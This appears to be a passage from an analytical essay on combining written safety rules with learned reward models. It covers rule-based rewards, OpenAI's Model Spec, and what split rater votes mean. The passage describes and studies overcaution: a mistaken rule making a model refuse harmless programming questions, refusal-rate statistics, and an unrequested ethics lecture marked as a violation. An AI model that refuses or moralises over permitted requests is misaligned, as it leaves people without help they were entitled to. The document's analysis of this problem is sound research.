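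A mistaken flag has no effect if no rule matches the prompt. For example, if the system flags a prompt about necklaces that raters would agree on, $w$ stays at 0 as long as the later steps work. A mistaken flag does harm when the system also picks the wrong rule. Suppose it classifies the question "How can I kill a Python process?" as violence, where the policy requires a refusal. The learned reward gives a helpful answer 0.9 and a refusal 0.1, while the grader, applying the wrong rule, gives them 0 and 1. If $w$ is 0.8, the refusal scores 0.82 and the helpful answer 0.18, so the policy model learns to refuse harmless programming questions. If $w$ is 0.3, the helpful answer scores 0.63 and the refusal 0.37.

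A weight of 0.3 gets both examples right, but only because the learned reward scored the two responses almost equally for the game and far apart for the Python question. A developer can't count on that pattern, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often scored the responses in diverging pairs about as far apart as those in agreed pairs. If the learned reward had favoured the sabotage instructions by 0.8, no weight would have got both examples right, because the rule would have needed a weight above 0.44, and the mistaken refusal starts to win at that same point.

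### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues built the rule-matching and grading steps at OpenAI (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). Their written policy sorted requests in four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) into categories and gave each category one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. A moderation model picked out relevant prompts by their content, without using rater disagreement.

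They wanted detailed rules because raters with loose instructions fall back on their own assumptions. In one experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

The method breaks each rule into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user's request. A grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. A weighted sum of these and a few related features is added to the learned reward:

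$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $a_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the written policy. The loss for each pair of ranked answers is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right)$$

If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by 1 point, so fitting adjusts the weights until the rules can outweigh the learned reward where the two conflict. In the mixture above, by contrast, a heavier rule shrinks the learned reward.

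The researchers compared three models. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also learned from human safety ratings, and one used the rules. People who didn't know which model had written which answer judged the results:

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

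The rules made the model slightly less safe but led to far fewer needless refusals. Part of the difference may come from how well each dataset was balanced. The first model trained on the human ratings refused every evaluation prompt it should have answered, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers had to fix the data. The judges were also team members who knew the policy well, so their verdicts show how closely each model followed the policy, not whether users would endorse it.

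In another experiment, Mu and colleagues used only the rules on safety-related prompts, and needless refusals rose slightly. This favours letting a rule outweigh the learned reward rather than replace it, since the learned reward still carries information about what makes an answer useful.

The choice of grader also matters a great deal. The smallest model averaged 44% accuracy on individual statements, the second largest 75% and the largest 94%. If a rule depends on three statements and the grader's errors are independent, the largest model would get all three right 82% of the time and the second largest only 42%.

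Other systems train models to follow written rules in different ways. For Sparrow, an earlier system that Mu and colleagues discuss, DeepMind trained a reward model to detect rule violations, using more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a language model apply written principles to generate training data. Mu and colleagues object that principles such as choosing the less harmful response leave the language model to decide what counts as harmful. The AI judges of Liu and colleagues also applied written rubrics, but disagreement between them cancelled a score instead of triggering a rule.

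A single study has combined prediction with rule-based grading, though not in training. Zhang and colleagues used prompts from Mu's work to find disagreements in MultiPref over whether to comply or refuse, and to label different kinds of refusal. They suggest that developers could remove flagged examples or have them "handled specially" during fine-tuning, but they didn't test any written rules.

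### Disputed subjects in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions meant to prevent serious harm. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, come next, followed by developer instructions and then user instructions. Guidelines have the least authority, and context alone can override them. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

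Political and cultural disputes mostly fall under defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts objectivity at the user level, so the model should stay objective until a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An earlier version of the spec included a rule that the model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

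An example in OpenAI's 2026 article shows how a rule can settle a dispute over tone. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the answer marked as a violation first asks the user to address the ethics of the business. Raters could easily disagree about which is better, but a grader with this example would have a basis for choosing between them.

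A default can settle a disagreement without imposing one side's preference on everyone. If raters disagree about how long an answer should be, a guideline can set the usual length and users can ask for a different one. Users can't override a root rule that requires refusal, so it needs a stronger justification. OpenAI says it imposes root rules only where it considers them necessary for the broad range of people who use its models.

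The Model Spec continues to change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. MultiPref's raters had disagreed about a prompt of this kind, the question that assumed Latinos are privileged.

OpenAI lists public feedback, problems found during development, changes in other policies, and new capabilities or products as the causes of most updates. The list doesn't include measured rater disagreement, but the development problems include ambiguities that reasonable people interpret differently, and predicted disagreement could help find these. A developer could group flagged prompts by subject, have people read a sample from each group, and check whether the written policy covers the dispute.

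A weak detector is much better suited to finding gaps in the policy than to controlling rewards. Suppose a missing rule affects ten contested prompts in a dataset, and the detector has a 23% chance of finding each one, as in the earlier illustration. If its misses are independent, it has a 93% chance of finding at least one of the ten, which may be enough for a reader to notice the gap. If the same detector controlled which prompts were rewarded under the rule, it would leave out about eight of the ten. However, misses on similar prompts will probably be correlated, so the detector could still miss a whole subject.

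### What a split vote means

Whether a written rule may override the raters depends on why the developer consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence, and holding authority to decide. Evidence can concern either a fact or the views of a community. The table applies these distinctions to four raters who split 2–2.

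| Role of the raters | What the split means | When a written rule may override it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Someone has misread what the designers want, or the instructions are unclear | Whenever it states the designers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | The vote doesn't favour either answer | When it rests on better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community may be divided | When it says how to act on the division |
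| Authority to decide | The raters haven't reached a decision | Only within limits set beforehand |

OpenAI used raters to extend its own judgment when it built InstructGPT. According to Coyne, it counted it against applicants for the job if their agreement with the researchers was below 75%. When a developer uses raters this way, a written rule states the same judgment more directly, and overriding a split vote does not wrong any particular person.

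Raters' votes can be strong evidence about a factual question even when the raters disagree. Suppose four raters judge which of two medication doses is correct, and each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. If the two doses were equally likely to be correct before the vote, the majority's choice is 84% likely to be correct after a 3–1 vote and 97% likely after a unanimous one. A developer would need a good reason, such as a reliable medical reference, to overrule either vote. After a 2–2 vote, the doses are still equally likely, so almost any further evidence should decide the matter.

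When the question is what a community finds offensive, the answer is the share of its members who object, but four votes are too few to estimate that share well. If only 20% of a community objected to a joke, four randomly chosen members would still split 2–2 about 15% of the time. A developer might write a rule that the model should avoid unprompted jokes that more than a third of people find offensive. The rule specifies how the model should respond to a given level of disagreement, but the developer still needs raters to measure that level.

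Authority is the most demanding role for raters. Coyne argues that they could hold it, much like a small legislature, if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agreed to be bound by their decisions. MultiPref's raters, recruited through Prolific, are not such a sample, so a rule that overrides their votes doesn't overturn a public decision, though it may still be a bad rule.

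Predicted votes have even less claim to authority. If representatives have a right to decide, they exercise it by voting, and a reward model's prediction of their votes isn't a decision they have made. The prediction can serve as evidence of opinion, if its errors are taken into account, or as a reason to ask a real panel.

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of question. Designers can mostly decide tone, while judging offensiveness requires evidence about community standards, and checking a drug dose requires evidence about facts. Political controversies require authority, and his example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks the choice to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

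In the election example, a representative panel could reasonably decide whether a model discusses elections, but its vote couldn't change who won. If the panel lets the model answer, evidence should determine its answer. Whoever sorts flagged prompts by type of dispute therefore has to separate questions of fact from questions about what the model should do, even within one prompt.

### Public input

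The public can also vote on the rules themselves. In Collective Constitutional AI, as Coyne describes it, an outside group picks the principles. The group is chosen because it is representative or has some other quality that makes it legitimate. A language model then applies the principles to answers, extending the group's judgment instead of the designers'. Nobody has to predict the group's vote on every prompt, because its members have voted on a rule that covers many prompts.

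Having a panel vote on principles brings back the problem of combining votes. If a principle passes by 55% to 45%, the minority can lose just as completely as it would under a majority label. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning others. A religious minority might lose every vote on jokes about its faith, so a panel may need rules that give such groups more influence.

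A related method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to extract principles from raters' judgments. On a contested subject, a developer could run it separately on each side's votes. For the religious joke, this might produce one principle in favour of humour on request and another against mocking people's beliefs. A panel could then choose between them or write a compromise, though nobody appears to have tested this use.

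OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments gives final approval. In Coyne's terms, the public supplies evidence but the company keeps the authority. This at least makes clear who is responsible for the result. Coyne worries about companies that claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control, because this makes responsibility for any harm appear to shift away from them.

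### Vague rules and real divisions

A vague rule can turn a dispute over answers into a dispute over what the rule means. Raters who disagreed about the video game might then disagree about whether a description of sabotage "would work in real life". OpenAI acknowledges that "be honest" isn't a complete decision procedure. It aims for rules precise enough that one reader can answer a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the answer follows the rule. A developer could test a rule by giving it to several raters with some answers and asking only whether each answer follows it. If the raters disagree as often as they did over which answer was better, the rule needs rewriting or more examples.

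Precise wording can also hide a poor choice. Suppose a policy is to refuse whenever anyone asked thinks compliance is unsafe, and 2% of people would object to a certain request. The chance of at least one objection is 8% if the developer asks four people and 87% if the developer asks a hundred, so the policy's effect depends on how many people are asked. A rule to refuse when a set share of a defined population objects would avoid this.

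The grader also has to interpret whatever the rule leaves open. Mu and colleagues measured its accuracy against labels they had assigned themselves, so 94% means agreement with the designers' reading of the rules. A grader asked for a general verdict could bring in the AI judges' preference for compliance. Narrow yes-or-no statements leave less room for this, and people can check them one at a time.

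The most serious objection is that a written rule may replace a real disagreement among raters with the developer's own view. A rule against religious jokes gives half of the raters in the earlier example everything they wanted and the other half nothing. Writing a rule down doesn't make it fair, and a company may prefer the rule that protects its reputation.

But the learned reward also favors one response over another, and that choice is harder to challenge than a written rule. If a reward model gives the joke 0.4 and the refusal 0.6, a user who objects has no stated reason to dispute and no wording to propose changing. The scores may also shift when the developer retrains the model on new votes, even if nobody decided they should. People can quote a published rule, compare it with cases it handles badly, and amend it. OpenAI also argues that published rules force any change to be explicit.

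This advantage depends on the published rules being the ones that govern training, and on models following them. OpenAI says the public Model Spec may leave out some details but is fully consistent with how OpenAI intends its models to behave. It also says its production models don't yet fully reflect the document. Outsiders can check part of this with published tests, such as the one in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which measures how well models follow the Model Spec.

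A developer could also publish how raters split next to each rule. For religious jokes, it might report that raters split evenly, along with who they were and why it chose the default. Users who disagree with the rule could then see that the developer had counted their objection, and could dispute its reasons or its choice of raters. The figures would have to come from real votes on the flagged prompts, not from predicted disagreement.
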